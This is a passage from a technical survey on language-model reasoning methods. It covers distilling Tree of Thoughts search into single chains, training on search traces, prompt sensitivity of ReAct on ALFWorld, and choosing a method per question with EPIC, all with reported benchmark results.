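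Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, trained models to write only the path that ToT would have chosen. For each training question, their program ran a ToT search with ten new thoughts per state and kept the best five at each level. It then paired every thought on the final path with the rejected alternatives at the same point. For a state s, a preferred thought w and a rejected thought l, training reduces

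−log σ(β · log[π(w | s) / π₀(w | s)] − β · log[π(l | s) / π₀(l | s)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.63. The method doesn't require correct answers, because the search determines which thoughts are preferred.

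The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven datasets covering questions, fact checks and arithmetic problems, with seconds per question in brackets. "Imitation" means ordinary training on only the chosen path.

| Model | Chain of thought | Imitation | Preference training | ToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36 | 38 | 41 (38) | 39 (1,749) |
| Llama 2 13B | 41 | 43 | 45 (56) | 46 (2,187) |
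| Mistral 7B | 45 | 46 | 49 (48) | 48 (4,229) |

The trained chain roughly matched the search and was 57.5 times faster on average. Searching on 200 training questions at 1,749 seconds each takes about 97 hours. The trained chain then saves about 1,711 seconds per question, so the total time saved equals the time spent on those searches after roughly 200 more questions.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from comparing individual steps than from comparing whole chains. When they paired whole chains, the opening that two chains shared cancelled out of the formula, so the model learned nothing from that opening, and accuracy fell below that of plain imitation. The intermediate scores mattered much less. Rejecting only the lowest-scored thoughts worked about as well as rejecting every thought that was not on the final path.

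The model loses the ability to compare alternatives on a new question. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama, ToT stayed well ahead on one set of multi-step questions, 36.3% to 30.3%. Training on searches from fewer than 80 questions made the small Llama worse on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, and it needed searches from about 120 to improve. Zhang and colleagues also picked kinds of task where ToT already helped, so their results don't show what happens when the search makes worse choices than the chain.

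In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) kept the mistakes in the training text. They used twelve simple solvers to generate 500,000 searches for Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with targets from 10 to 100. They wrote each search as one string of text, including its dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only 57% of the searches reached a solution. A model of 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these strings, solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the same model trained instead on 500,000 shortest solutions.

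The trained model did slightly worse than the average solver it had learned from, though it also had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per search. After further training on its own successes, it solved 36% of the problems that the solvers had failed on. But searching still uses many tokens, because the model writes out every dead end. Gandhi and colleagues used only four starting numbers partly because a search with five could run to 60,000 tokens, and their model could process only 4,096.

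A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), gives such a model part of the best solution as a hint. The model can continue from the hint, even though its training data contained no text that began this way. However, it assigns the resulting text a low probability, and training on text so unlike what it normally generates could damage its ability to search.

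Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, instead discarded the reasoning. They had Llama 2 70B answer unlabelled questions with a multi-step method and kept the answers that agreed across repeated samples or reworded inputs. They then trained the same model to give those answers directly. The table shows accuracy in percent, with tokens per answer in brackets. In the first two tasks, the multi-step method rephrases the question before answering it. In the third, it first removes biased material from the prompt.

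| Task | Direct answer | Two-step method | Direct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 (27) | 44.5 (42) | 98.0 (26) |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 (62) | 77.2 (112) | 75.7 (50) |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6 (165) | 76.0 (147) | 81.3 (56) |

The 98% partly reflects practice at the task, because training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised the letter score to 69.5%. The same training gave no gain on coin flips, so the benefit there must have come from the two-step method. Yu and colleagues could not transfer the gains from chain of thought on difficult mathematics. They list ToT among the methods that one might compress but did not test it. A model trained to answer directly also leaves no reasoning for anyone to check.

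Newer results in mathematics are more encouraging. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested a model that can answer with or without a separate thinking phase. Across three contests, the model averaged 67.7% with thinking and 21.8% without. Using its thinking mode as the teacher raised the score without thinking to between 50.8% and 55.7%, closing 63% to 74% of the gap. Using the non-thinking mode as the teacher raised it to only 23.8%. Scores with thinking barely changed in either case, so the training seems to have transferred an existing ability to the non-thinking mode without improving it. This need not contradict the earlier failure in mathematics, because a model can still write out its working in its answer when the thinking phase is off.

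Passing reasoning from a strong model to a weak one is harder. According to *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues), this often fails because ordinary models can imitate the strong model's reasoning but perform very poorly when they have to reason on their own.

### When the examples, the task or the model change

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) extended the study in which Verma and colleagues found that ReAct depends on examples that closely resemble the task. ALFWorld has six kinds of household chore, and the original ReAct prompts always contained two examples of the same kind as the task. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of now-obsolete models on 60 or 134 tasks.

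| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of chore, actions only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Same kind, with thoughts (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| ReAct, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| ReAct, one example of another kind | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| ReAct, both examples of another kind | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

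Every model's success rate fell below 7% when both examples came from a different kind of chore than the task, even though the chores share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task involved two. With all the reasoning moved to the start of each example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate still dropped from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another kind of chore.

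A designer who doesn't know which kind of chore the model will get can include one example of each. With six examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude Opus scored 32.0%, 23.3% and 50.0%, close to their original ReAct results. This works for six kinds of chore, but an agent on the open web may face thousands of kinds of task.

The results from the simulated store WebShop are less convincing. No model exceeded 8% with any prompt, far below the 40% in the original ReAct experiments. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping instructions resembled the examples less. But Zhou and colleagues had measured 28% for ReAct with GPT-3.5 on the same store, so part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups ran the test.

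Prompts can also fail to transfer between models. GPT-4o solved none of the ALFWorld tasks with any version of the prompt, although the older GPT-4 solved 70% with one version. Verma and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku produced no correctly formed actions from the ReAct prompt. Extra instructions about the format helped two larger Claude models but not Haiku. Failures this complete suggest that a model can't use the format, and they are weak evidence of whether it can plan.

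The value of a whole method also depends on the model. Few-shot examples helped GPT-3 but not DeepSeek-R1, and ToT helped GPT-4 far more than GPT-3.5. General descriptions of a task may transfer between models better than solved examples do. In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), a model writes an abstract description of a problem before correcting its answer, and giving these descriptions to less capable models improved their corrections too.

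### Choosing a method for each question

If no method wins everywhere, a program could choose one for each question. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, built such a program, called EPIC. They ran 81 methods on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, all with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The methods included single chains, best of n, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with various settings. Each method received a utility for each question:

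u = λa + (1 − λ)(1 − c)

Here a is the method's accuracy on the question, c is its token use on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight given to accuracy. With λ = 0.25, a method that is always right but has a token use of 0.6 has a utility of 0.55. A method that is right 80% of the time with a token use of 0.1 has a utility of 0.875, so the program selects it. A small network then learns to predict from a question's text which method has the highest utility, so it can choose one before the model writes anything.

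These are the results on the 500 problems of MATH500.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 83.2% | 620 |
| Beam search | 85.2% | 2,638 |
| MCTS | 85.4% | 4,338 |
| Best of 16 | 86.8% | 10,036 |
| EPIC, λ = 0.25 | 86.4% | 1,859 |
| EPIC, λ = 1 | 89.4% | 6,922 |
| At least one of the 81 methods correct | 91.2% | – |

EPIC's clearest benefit is that it came within two problems of best of 16 with less than a fifth of the tokens. At its most accurate setting, it solved 13 more problems than best of 16, while a perfect chooser could have solved 22 more than best of 16. With so many methods, some of those 22 may have been solved by chance. None of the 81 methods solved the remaining 44 problems, so the methods share most of their failures. A better model offers more room for improvement, since Gemma 4 31B solved 95.0% of the same problems just by reasoning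 at length.

EPIC's chooser carried over to GSM8K without further training, scoring 95.0% compared with 94.3% for best of eight, the strongest single method listed. But best of two reached 94.0% with less than a third of EPIC's tokens, so the choice of method makes little difference to accuracy on problems this easy. Preparing the chooser took more than 600,000 runs of the model, and each new method would need its own runs on the training problems.

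### Testing a model with only one method

A low score with one prompting method is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. GPT-4 solved 26.7% of the ALFWorld chores with ReAct and 70.0% with the same examples stripped of their thoughts. Its scores in the Game of 24 differed even more between a single chain and ToT. A high score can overstate a model's ability if the examples match the test too closely, as Claude Opus's fall from 56.6% to 6.6% shows.

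None of these studies sets out a full procedure for testing models, but their results support a few precautions. A tester can try a direct prompt, a prompt that asks for reasoning and a method that draws several samples, and can repeat few-shot tests with examples from other tasks. Publishing the method and its token use with the score would make the result easier to interpret. Comparisons between models need particular care because a fixed prompt may suit one model and not the other. For example, testers who had used only the ALFWorld prompts above would have concluded that GPT-4o couldn't do household chores in a text game.
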